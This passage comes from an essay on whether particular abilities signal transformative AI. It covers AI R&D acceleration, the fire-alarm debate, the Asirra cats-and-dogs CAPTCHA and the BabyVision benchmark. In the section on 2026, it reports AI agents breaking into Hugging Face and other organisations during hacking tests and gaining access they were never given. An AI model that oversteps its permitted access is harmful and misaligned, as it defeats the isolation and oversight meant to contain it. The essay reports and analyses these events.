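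Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken at face value, four fifths of a doubling means that AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, just short of Anthropic's threshold. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had probably crossed it already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from July had crossed it.

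Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Anthropic changed its position within days. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that according to a document dated 9 November, the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. So Anthropic no longer denies a doubling, but it has not reported observing a sustained one that it can attribute to its current models.

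People also remain in charge of the work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him very sceptically, because Anthropic had just floated on the stock market and no outsider can check its account.

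Most of these gains are in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train a model by rewarding answers that software confirms are correct. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself cautions that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks.

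In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He also finds that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, the length of task that models could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's trend would imply. The best model scored 12% on GDPx, a benchmark of valuable professional work described in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026).

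AI has clearly advanced at adult work without seeing or learning as a child does. Nobody has yet observed the last part of Demski's argument, in which AI's lead in programming transforms the world or fixes AI's other weaknesses. If messy work turns out to need children's flexible learning, the acceleration could stall before either happens.

### What a machine that stayed four could do

Software that had exactly the abilities of an attentive four-year-old and never improved could name the things in a photograph, detect that a drawing of a bicycle is missing a wheel, and pass on a short message. Existing programs do most of this cheaply. The childlike software could not read a contract or plan a week's deliveries, and someone would have to supervise it.

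Much greater knowledge alone does not make a system employable. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* noted that the models of the time could not reliably do fairly unskilled office work, such as remote assistance to an executive. They seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, as four-year-olds do when given an errand with several parts.

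A robot body would make the machine more valuable. It could clear a table, sort laundry and put away shopping, and Josh Tenenbaum expected even an eighteen-month-old's mind to be very useful in a robot. But people would use it only where it was reliable enough. Some jobs are worth automating only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a robot that safely shelved only nine glasses in ten would be too unreliable to be helpful.

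Copying an AI with a four-year-old's abilities would add workers without improving their judgement, so even a million copies could not design a bridge. Their effect on the economy would therefore depend on how much of its work a four-year-old could do. Suppose, for illustration, that this work accounts for 5% of all production costs and robots did it for free. The economy could then produce its current output with 95% of the resources, so output would rise by about 5%, once. To pass the test of 15% growth in a year, with ordinary growth supplying 3%, the robots would have to free about 10% of all resources within that year. This rough estimate ignores what owners could produce by building more robots than the workers they replace, so the true effect could be larger. Still, an AI that never progressed beyond a four-year-old's abilities looks unlikely to pass.

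Whether a childlike AI would be enough to transform the world depends most on whether it can learn. A machine that learned as a child does would not stay at the level of a four-year-old. Its owner could teach one robot to stack shelves and copy the skill to all the others, and after that the outcome would depend on how far its mind could develop. A company would also be unlikely to build a four-year-old's mind and leave out everything that language models already know. The claim that childlike ability is not sufficient is therefore much harder to defend for the machine people would probably build than for one frozen at a four-year-old's level. A forecaster therefore needs to know which kind of machine a milestone describes. If the forecaster who allows that AI could skip this step saw a learning machine, she might keep her estimates that the milestone had a 40% chance of appearing if transformative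 AI was near and a 10% chance if it was far off. Her probability that transformative AI was near would then rise from 20% to 50%. A frozen machine could easily exist in a world where transformative AI was far off, so she might raise the 10% to 30%, and her probability would reach only 25%.

### The trouble with school ages

Much public discussion avoids these distinctions by comparing models to children of different ages. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized this comparison in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He likened successive models to students, from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler, then extended the trend to AI that could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Demski drew up a similar list for his debate, starting from the quality of the models' writing.

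| Model | Year | Demski | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | elementary school | – |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | middle school | preschooler |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | high school | elementary school |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | undergraduate, in all subjects | smart high-school student |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | graduate school, in all subjects | – |

The two men disagree by most of a decade about where to place GPT-2. Each could defend his choice, because the answer depends on which of its abilities one looks at.

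Demski acknowledged that GPT-4 still made elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic, even though it did very well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. He also acknowledged that language models lagged behind people on visual puzzles and in their intuitions about physical objects. He had used the list to suggest that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level, but he conceded that this argument fails as it stands, because models that learn from human writing might well level off near the standard of that writing.

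A child's school year is informative because her abilities develop roughly together. A teacher who hears that a new pupil is in third grade can guess that the girl reads short books, does simple sums and can find her own coat. She could infer almost nothing from the same label about a machine whose abilities are uneven. GPT-2, the 2019 model that Aschenbrenner likened to a preschooler, worked only with text and could not have looked for a ball under a sofa. Taken literally, his label would mean that AI had already matched a young child that year.

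Describing AI progress in school ages also implies that the steps between ages are equal. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) contrasts this with temperature, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. No measure of AI has equal steps, so a small rise in a score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The school scale also has no grades left for recent models. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results, and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, scores 161. Both are well past "graduate school" on Demski's list, but the index doesn't measure whether either model could make a cup of coffee.

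## The case that no single ability will serve as an agreed sign

Two forecasters who start with the same estimate can disagree after seeing the same machine. Suppose both give transformative AI a 20% chance within ten years. The first thinks a child-like machine is 24 times as likely to appear if transformative AI is near as if it is not, while the second thinks it is only 1.2 times as likely. When the machine appears, the first forecaster's estimate rises to 86% and the second's to 23%.

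People who doubt that any single ability could be an agreed sign have two separate reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, expects people to dispute every sign until AGI exists. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think there will be no sudden change to signal. Either view could be right even if the other is wrong, because Yudkowsky is predicting what people will agree on, while Kapoor and Narayanan are making a claim about cause and effect.

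### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, smoke began to come through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did so when they sat with two actors told to ignore it. When three ordinary students sat together, somebody reported it in three of eight groups, according to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico.

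If each of the three had been as likely to act as a student alone, at least one would have spoken up in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between that and the observed result. *Bystander Effect*, a page from FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, reports that later studies support the general finding that people are slower to respond when others are present.

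The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student is privately worried but tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. They look calm too, so everyone concludes that there is probably nothing wrong.

Yudkowsky used the experiment in a 2017 essay to argue that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He pointed out that smoke coming under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people hesitate over smoke and leave when they hear an alarm. He argued that they leave because an alarm creates common knowledge. Everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. The equivalent for AI would be an event after which anyone could say that AGI was close, and act on it, without embarrassment. He predicted that no such event would happen before AGI itself. He thought there might be signs, like the smoke,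 but that people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

Yudkowsky gave examples of insiders who failed to foresee their own breakthroughs. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed group knows, while everyone else judges how near it is by what they know themselves. He concluded that many researchers will believe AGI is near only when they can see how to build it, which is too late for a warning. He chose his examples because they were surprises, so they don't show how often insiders are surprised. He acknowledged that people also said "fifty years" when it was fifty years.

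Katja Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasts, agrees with about half of the essay but thinks it is wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. A 1979 fire in a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where customers had been oddly unwilling to leave their meals. Grace thinks groups usually come to take a danger seriously as evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early. She is agnostic about whether AGI will have a fire alarm, but doubts that people need one.

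A reader of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* replied in a comment that the rarity of alarms is the problem. Common knowledge takes effort to create, and for most dangers nobody has made that effort. Much of Grace's evidence is informal, including films and a collection of tweets about people ignoring fire alarms, but it is enough to cast doubt on the idea that an agreed sign, if one existed, would reliably make people act.

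### What the panel thought impossible

At a conference not long before he wrote the essay, Yudkowsky listened to a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident could not happen in the next two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers. One said no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, where the best result was then between 50 and 60%.

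A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense. In "the jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", "it" means the jug, but if "tall" is replaced with "small", "it" means the cupboard. Both panellists had chosen things that children do, since many six-year-olds could manage this example and could empty a dishwasher.

The Winograd forecast seems to have held, though only just. The two years ended around the start of 2019, and by the end of that year language models were scoring about 90%. The dishwasher is harder to judge. Companies have since filmed robots unloading one, but a film doesn't show how many attempts it took, and the panellist didn't say whether the robot must cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. Brooks has doubts about home robots, so he would probably want more evidence.

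Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence about the distant future was not based on a real model of progress. If they could say what would still be impossible after ten years of research, they should easily have been able to say what would be impossible after two. This is a fair challenge to anyone who rules out particular feats, but it works less well against someone who merely thinks AGI is far off. An economist can be confident that a poor country will take decades to become rich without knowing which of its industries will grow next year.

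He also cited a survey of 352 researchers, led by Grace, in which forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, while those asked about every *occupation* gave even odds within 121 years. The second group had first estimated dates for several jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later. Whatever the reason, experts whose estimates move by 77 years with the form of the question are unlikely to agree on what a new result means.

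### The AI effect

Once a machine can do something, people often stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, a pattern known as the AI effect. Chess was a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered much less in debates about intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, it received little news coverage. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks people reclassify each ability that machines gain as merely mechanical in order to keep something distinctive for themselves.

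Yudkowsky gives a more charitable explanation. Suppose experts think ten tasks are equally hard, but are wrong about each by a different amount. The first task a machine manages will probably be one that was easier than they thought. So even honest judges should think less of a test once a machine has passed it. In 1997 people learned something about computers, but also that a machine can play superb chess without being able to do much else.

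When people stop treating an ability as a sign once a machine has it, they may have discovered that the test was a poor proxy, or they may have moved the goalposts to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. One way to tell is to look at which other abilities they expected to come with it before any machine had it. If they thought a chess champion would also have to reason well about other things, Deep Blue proved them wrong about chess, and they were right to stop using it as a sign. If the other abilities do appear and the same people dismiss those too, they have moved the goalposts.

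Winograd schemas are an intermediate case. Their supporters expected a program that could resolve the ambiguous pronouns in them to have common sense, which should carry over to new sentences. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and three colleagues released WinoGrande, a much larger set from which they had removed many sentences that a program could solve by word association. A model that scored 90% on the original schemas scored 79% on WinoGrande, where people scored 94% and guessing would score 50%. The model kept most of its advantage over guessing, so the original test had measured a real ability but overstated it.

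The Turing test is stronger evidence of moved goalposts. Language models that hold a conversation can also translate, summarise a report and write working programs, which is much of what people once expected a conversational machine to do. Someone who would have accepted these abilities as enough in 1995 but dismisses them now should explain the change, unless they always required lasting memory as well, which the models still do badly at. Checking for moved goalposts in this way depends on people having recorded their expectations, and usually they have not.

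People can also settle a dispute by appointing a judge. Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement, as revised in October 2025, requires an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether it has. The panel could settle the question for the purposes of the contract, but nobody outside the two companies has agreed to accept its decision.

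### Why an ability might change nothing suddenly

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and its effects were immediate. They argue that AGI will have neither property. When OpenAI released its o3 model, some well-known commentators called it a kind of AGI and others saw a marginal improvement.

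Their main argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. A new ability has to become a useful product. Firms then have to retrain staff and reorganise work, and governments may have to change the law. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the early stages with programming. A language model comes first, then a code editor built on it, and then individuals use it to make simple apps. Electricity and computing took decades to spread. Even during the industrial revolution, growth averaged under 3% a year, and it was remarkable for how long it continued.

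Growth is a flawed measure of transformative AI, because the industrial revolution would have failed a test of 15% growth in a year. If AI follows the same pattern, it could meet Karnofsky's original definition without ever meeting the terms of MacAskill's bet.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to have transformative effects long before it is fully humanlike, because it can be superhuman in some ways and still lack a toddler's understanding of the world. They also argue that a system's effects depend on what people let it do, so nobody can tell when it is released whether it will be transformative.

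If they are right, a child-like machine could still be good evidence of a slow change, though it would not mark a sudden one. If such a machine appeared in 2027 and took thirty years to spread, a forecaster should barely change her estimate of the chance of transformative AI within ten years, but she might change her forty-year estimate a great deal.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weakest where diffusion is fastest, as in AI companies, which use their own models as soon as they have them. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed suggests that this use already matters. Kapoor and Narayanan concede they could be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself, and they want early warning systems for it. They claim only that definitions of AGI do not capture this danger.

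In an interview, Narayanan described a fairly near future in which company heads could hand most of their big decisions to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such systems would be AGI or close to it. That is mainly an objection to the word "normal", since even AGI might spread slowly. But an AI that could run a company might also be good at reorganising one, and the time companies take to reorganise is one of the delays that Kapoor and Narayanan's argument relies on.

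### Whether 2026 sounded an alarm

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, it said it would pause training of its most capable models. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. By contrast, when thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, no leading company announced one.

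On 12 September, Amodei of Anthropic then published an essay appealing for caution, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. The essay worked rather as Yudkowsky says a fire alarm does, because once one rival had called for caution, the others could agree without looking timid. They may also have had commercial reasons, since each would benefit if the others slowed down.

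Others reacted less strongly to the same news. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. President Trump said he would never "stifle" AI. He and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, but it has no legal force. Investors were not visibly frightened either. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

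Yudkowsky's central prediction has therefore held, because there is still no sign that everyone accepts. He exempts only AGI itself, so the prediction is hard to refute. Grace's description fits the details of the year better. Evidence accumulated, some prominent people spoke up, and concern spread unevenly. None of this required a machine with a child's abilities, since an agent can break into a company's servers without being able to tell a toy giraffe from a real one.

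The break-ins are more awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan. They distinguish an AI's capability, or how well it solves the tasks people set it, from its power to change the world around it, which they say people can choose to withhold. OpenAI had not given its agents access to Hugging Face, but the agents got it anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that people had built the test badly and that better isolation would have contained the agents. That may be true of the agents of 2026, but withholding power from a system gets harder as it gets better at breaking in.

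## What happened when machines learned to tell cats from dogs

Most arguments about signs of transformative AI concern machines that nobody has built, but machines learned to tell cats from dogs more than ten years ago, so the consequences have had time to appear. Experts had also recorded in advance how hard they thought the task would be for a machine.

### The Asirra test

Websites want to stop spammers' programs from signing up for thousands of email accounts, as The Spokesman-Review's *Find the Felines* explained in 2007. Many use a CAPTCHA, a task that is easy for people and hard for programs. At the time this usually meant reading distorted letters. *Asirra*, a 2007 Microsoft paper by Elson, Douceur and colleagues, proposed showing users twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asking them to pick out the cats. The photographs came from Petfinder, a site that finds homes for animals.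 Its collection had three million photographs, which animal shelters had already labelled. People passed 99.6% of the time, in under 30 seconds. One tester's four-year-old kept asking to play the game again, according to a passage from the paper on Hugging Face's page for the photographs.

Elson and colleagues expected programs to pass at most once in 54,000 attempts, "barring a major advance in machine vision". Random guessing would pass a single challenge once in 4,096 attempts (0.5¹²), so their figure presumably includes extra safeguards they proposed. The Hugging Face page also quotes Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning contests, on an informal poll in which computer vision experts said that getting much more than 60% of the photographs right would take a major advance. A program that got 60% right would pass one challenge in 459.

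A program soon proved the experts wrong. In *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (2008), Golle reported that it got 82.7% of the photographs right. It measured colours and textures, then sorted the photographs with support vector machines, a standard method for finding a boundary between two groups of examples. Its chance of getting twelve right in a row was 0.827¹², or about 10%, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.2%. That is high enough for a spammer if the website lets the program keep trying. Golle still thought websites could use Asirra with one of its designers' safeguards.

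In 2012, Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues reached 92.9% accuracy with a different method in *Cats and Dogs*. Their program looked for the animal's face, using one flexible template for cats and another for dogs. Each template had a main part joined by imaginary springs to eight smaller parts, so it could stretch to fit each animal.

From September 2013 to February 2014, Kaggle then ran a contest on the same kind of photographs. Lopez's *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs* (2013) reports that the first prize was a $76 donation to an animal charity and that the leading entry reached 96.7% accuracy within about two weeks. Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9%, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014). He used deep learning, which trains a network with many layers of simple calculations.

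| Who or what sorted the photographs | Correct per photograph | Chance of passing twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.02% |
| The experts' threshold for a major advance | 60% | 0.2% |
| Colour and texture program, 2008 | 82.7% | 10% |
| Face template program, 2012 | 92.9% | 41% |
| Deep learning, 2014 | 98.9% | 88% |
| People | about 99.97% | 99.6% |

The last column assumes that mistakes on different photographs are independent, as does the per-photograph figure for people, which is calculated from their pass rate. On these figures, people made about one mistake in 3,000 photographs and the winning program made one in 91. The program would therefore have passed Asirra most of the time despite being much worse than people at telling cats from dogs.

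### How a network learns to sort the photographs

A colour photograph is stored as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Sermanet's program was a convolutional network, which begins by moving small filters across this grid. A filter is a square of numbers called weights. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the results.

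Suppose a filter has three rows and three columns, with weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On a plain wall all the pixel values are equal, so the weighted sum is zero. If the pixels on the left show a dark chair leg and have a value of 10, and those on the right have a value of 200, the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10 = 570. This filter therefore detects vertical edges. The network uses the same weights at every position, so it can find such an edge anywhere in the picture.

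The network then pools the results, for example by keeping only the largest one in each small neighbourhood. Pooling means that shifting the cat slightly to one side makes little difference. The pooled results form a new grid, which goes to another layer of filters. *Dogs vs. Cats* (2017), a programmer's guide to this task, describes how early layers respond to lines and later ones to combinations of lines, until some respond to whole shapes such as faces.

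The last layer multiplies each of the final results by a weight and adds them up to get a single number, z. It turns z into a probability:

probability of dog = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 0, the network gives the photograph a 50% chance of showing a dog. If z is 2, it gives 88%.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. In the simplest case they start as random numbers, so the network's first answers are guesses. Training then repeats four steps:

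1. The network calculates a probability for a photograph that a person has already labelled.
2. The training program measures the error, usually as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If it gave a dog only a 30% chance of being a dog, the error is 1.20.
3. A procedure called backpropagation works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the error.
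4. The program moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The same dog might now get 35%, for an error of 1.05.

After many thousands of such adjustments, the researchers test the network on photographs it did not train on.

None of this requires an idea of what a cat is. In the version of the photographs on Hugging Face, cats are labeled 0 and dogs 1. If someone swapped all the labels before training, the network would learn just as well and would label cats as dogs. It needs only a pattern in the pixels that separates the two groups. If most of the cats were on sofas and most of the dogs on grass, it could reduce its error by detecting sofas and grass. It would still assign a photograph of a toaster a probability of being a dog. The network may well learn something like a description of a cat's face, which is part of what a child knows about cats, but that description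 isn't connected to anything else about them.

The leading contestants started with networks already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. FastML's *Classifying images with a pre-trained deep network* describes two such networks, Sermanet's OverFeat and a rival from Berkeley. Their filters already detected useful shapes, so contestants could keep the filters and train only a new final step on the pet pictures.

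This made the task easy. Rosebrock later showed how to do it with a freely available network in *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition*, a guide published on Microsoft's website. Processing 25,000 photographs took just under 23 minutes, and training the final step took 36 seconds. His system scored 98.89% on photographs he had set aside, which isn't quite the same as a contest score because he did not use Kaggle's test photographs.

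### The cat neuron and the three-year-old

The most famous cat recogniser of the period learned without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network for three days on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They used 1,000 machines at Google and techniques from Stanford for learning from raw images. The network had to encode each image and then reconstruct it. Afterwards the researchers looked for individual artificial neurons that responded mainly to one kind of thing. They found one for human faces, one for human bodies and one for cat faces.

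According to Stanford Engineering's *Fei-Fei Li*, a computer recognising a cat "made global news", which probably refers to this network. The cat neuron was not very accurate. It classified 74.8% of test pictures correctly, while answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8%. The researchers also needed labelled pictures to find which neuron responded to cats.

After further training with labels, the network put 15.8% of ImageNet pictures into the correct one of about 22,000 categories, up from the previous best of 9.3%. The same network scored 13.6% when it skipped the initial training on unlabelled pictures. So about two thirds of the improvement came from training a very large network on labelled pictures, a method much closer to the one that won the pet contest.

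Le and colleagues suggested that a baby could, in principle, learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them, without guidance or reward. They did not claim that their network saw as well as a baby.

In a talk in March 2015, Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind ImageNet, took as her standard a three-year-old, who can look at a photograph and describe what is happening. Li's team had first trained computers to name the objects in a picture, and the next step was to describe the picture in a sentence. According to PetaPixel's *How Humans Are Teaching Computers To See and Understand Photos* (2015), some of the results were remarkable and others showed how much work remained. A few months earlier, Li had called software that describes pictures "an important milestone" (Abate, 2014).

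PetaPixel also mentions a Microsoft system that mislabelled 4.94% of pictures in an ImageNet test, compared with 5.1% for people. So computers could beat adults at labelling photographs in the same year that Li was still using a three-year-old as a target. The two facts are consistent because labelling is only a small part of seeing. Stanford Engineering lists four stages in Li's account of real computer vision: identifying objects, recognising particular people, classifying actions and telling the story of a scene. Sorting cats from dogs belongs to the first stage and covers only two kinds of object.

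Li still thinks a great deal is missing. In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, she called language models "wordsmiths in the dark". In a passage quoted in UVA School of Data Science's *Spatial Intelligence*, she added that the best models that handle images rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. She co-founded a company that works on this problem, so she has a commercial reason to emphasise it.

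### What a two-year-old does with a cat

Every picture in the contest showed either a cat or a dog, so a program only had to choose between two answers. A two-year-old naming animals isn't given a list of possible answers. She may well call a ferret a cat, but her father can correct her, and she can use the new word when she sees another ferret. Surveys of AI researchers list recognising a new kind of object from one example as a separate milestone.

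She also recognises cats in toys and drawings, as Brooks's child does with giraffes. All the contest photographs showed real pets, so a score of 98.9% did not measure that ability.

Above all, a young child connects what she sees with what she can do. She knows that the cat on the sofa has a back she cannot see, that it may scratch, and that the toy cat won't. Brooks's chair example is about the same ability. A label of 0 or 1 contains none of this knowledge. *Helping robots see the big picture*, written about two years after deep learning transformed machine vision, reports that machines did very well at some narrow visual tasks but did poorly in everyday surroundings. Roboticists worried that deep learning would not give machines an understanding of objects in three dimensions.

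The network had one small part of a child's ability, but it could sort 25,000 photographs in half an hour, far faster than any person.

### Whether it was a sign of anything

A forecaster in 2014 had good reasons to ignore the result. Experts had said that beating 60% by much would take a major advance, and Golle then did it with colours, textures and a standard method. If several different methods can do well on a test, passing it is weak evidence that any one of them is important. The achievement also had little effect beyond making some websites find another way to keep programs out. Nor was the evidence for deep learning new. According to an interview with Li in Communications of the ACM, ImageNet brought wide attention to the deep networks of Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, whose breakthrough came in 2012, before the pet contest began.

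The case for taking the result seriously rests on the leading contestants' methods. Earlier, Golle had chosen colours and textures that suited these photographs, and Parkhi's team had built templates for the faces of cats and dogs. Sermanet used a general network that had already won an ImageNet contest for locating objects, according to KDnuggets. The runner-up apparently used the network from Berkeley. FastML's *Yesterday a kaggler, today a Kaggle master* describes an entry that came eighth out of 215 by adding simple classifiers to those same two networks. These contestants would have needed new labelled pictures but little new design to move from pets to X-rays.

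The same researchers soon applied the same methods to harder problems. Sermanet joined a Google team with Yangqing Jia, who had built one of the rival pet networks. The team's system, described in Google Research's *Building a deeper understanding of images*, located many objects in cluttered scenes. Deep learning later produced AlphaGo and today's language models, so anyone who concluded in 2014 that it would spread far beyond pets was right.

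I think the first case better describes the task, and the second better describes the method. A task matters if doing it changes something, as driving a lorry without a driver would, while a method matters if it also works on many other tasks. We can't tell from the score alone whether the method does, because a program built specially for pets might also have reached 98.9%.

Suppose that in 2014 a forecaster gave a 20% chance that one method would take over most of machine vision within five years. She might have thought that some program had a 90% chance of telling cats from dogs with 98% accuracy if this takeover was coming, and a 60% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so news of a program's success would raise her estimate from 20% to only about 27%. She might have given a network trained mainly on other objects an 80% chance of reaching 98% if the takeover was coming,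 and a 20% chance if it wasn't. That ratio is 4, so news of this network's success would raise her estimate from 20% to 50%. In this invented example, she learns much more if she also asks how the program worked.

Predicting that deep learning would spread was still very different from predicting transformative AI. Ten years after the contest, the world economy was growing at about its usual rate, so a forecaster who took the result as a sign of 15% growth within a decade would have been wrong. If deep learning does eventually transform the world, the contest will have been an early success for the right method, but it gave almost no information about when that transformation would happen.

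## How AI systems score on tests made for children

Puzzle books for children demand more than choosing well between two labels, which was enough to win the pet contest. A child may have to follow a tangled string from a kite to its owner, find the one fish that differs from the others, or count the blocks in a pile. These puzzles need very little knowledge, so they seem like a good test of whether a machine sees as a child does. In January 2026 the best AI models did badly on them. By November, companies were reporting scores close to those of adults, though the highest scores came from models that could write programs to analyse the pictures.

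### BabyVision

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, presented 388 puzzles, each with its own picture. The puzzles are of 22 types, in four groups:

- fine discrimination, such as finding the odd one out or matching a figure to its shadow (eight types)
- visual tracking, such as following a line or solving a maze (five types)
- spatial perception, such as counting stacked blocks or imagining folded paper (five types)
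- visual patterns, such as working out how a shape turns from one picture to the next (four types).

A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture without using the picture. In an earlier study, a model scored 42.9% on a college-level test of picture questions from the text alone. Chen and colleagues tried to build a test that rules this out. They started with about 100 example pictures, guided by textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and searched the web for similar ones. They removed pictures that contained much text or required cultural knowledge, which left about 4,000. For each usable picture, someone wrote a question, an answer and an explanation of how to reach the answer by looking. Two experts then checked each question independently, and the team kept it only if both agreed on the answer and the reasoning. The questions average 26 words,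 and about two thirds require writing an answer rather than picking one from a list.

The full test has 388 puzzles, too many for a three-year-old, so the team chose 20 for a smaller test, BabyVision-Mini, which children could finish in a 45-minute class. Twenty children at each of four ages (three, six, ten and twelve) took the smaller test. Sixteen adults with university degrees took the full test.

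| Who took the full test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 34.4% |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | 22.2% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 14.2% |

On the smaller test, most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview was consistently above that level, and it trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points.

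The comparison with children is rough. On a 20-question test, a difference of 20 percentage points is only four questions. A model that could solve half of all such puzzles might easily score 40% or 60%, depending on which puzzles were on the test. The children all came from one school population, and the researchers warn that other children might do better or worse.

No child took the full test, so nobody knows what a typical six-year-old would score on it. A later report that some model has scored 80% on the full test therefore cannot be matched to a child's age. Some of the puzzles are clearly too hard for a three-year-old, since even the adults solved only 78% of the cube-unfolding puzzles.

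### Tangled lines and stacked blocks

In one tracking puzzle, winding lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the solver has to say which item goes in which bin. Gemini 3 Pro Preview worked through the puzzle in words. It described the cup's line as curving down, running along the bottom and rising to the green bin, but it had switched lines at a crossing, and the cup's line leads to the blue bin. It swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core and got only the newspaper right.

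Random guessing would solve that puzzle one time in six. Across all the puzzles about connecting lines, Gemini got 13.2% right and GPT-5.2 got 31.6%, while adults got 89.5%.

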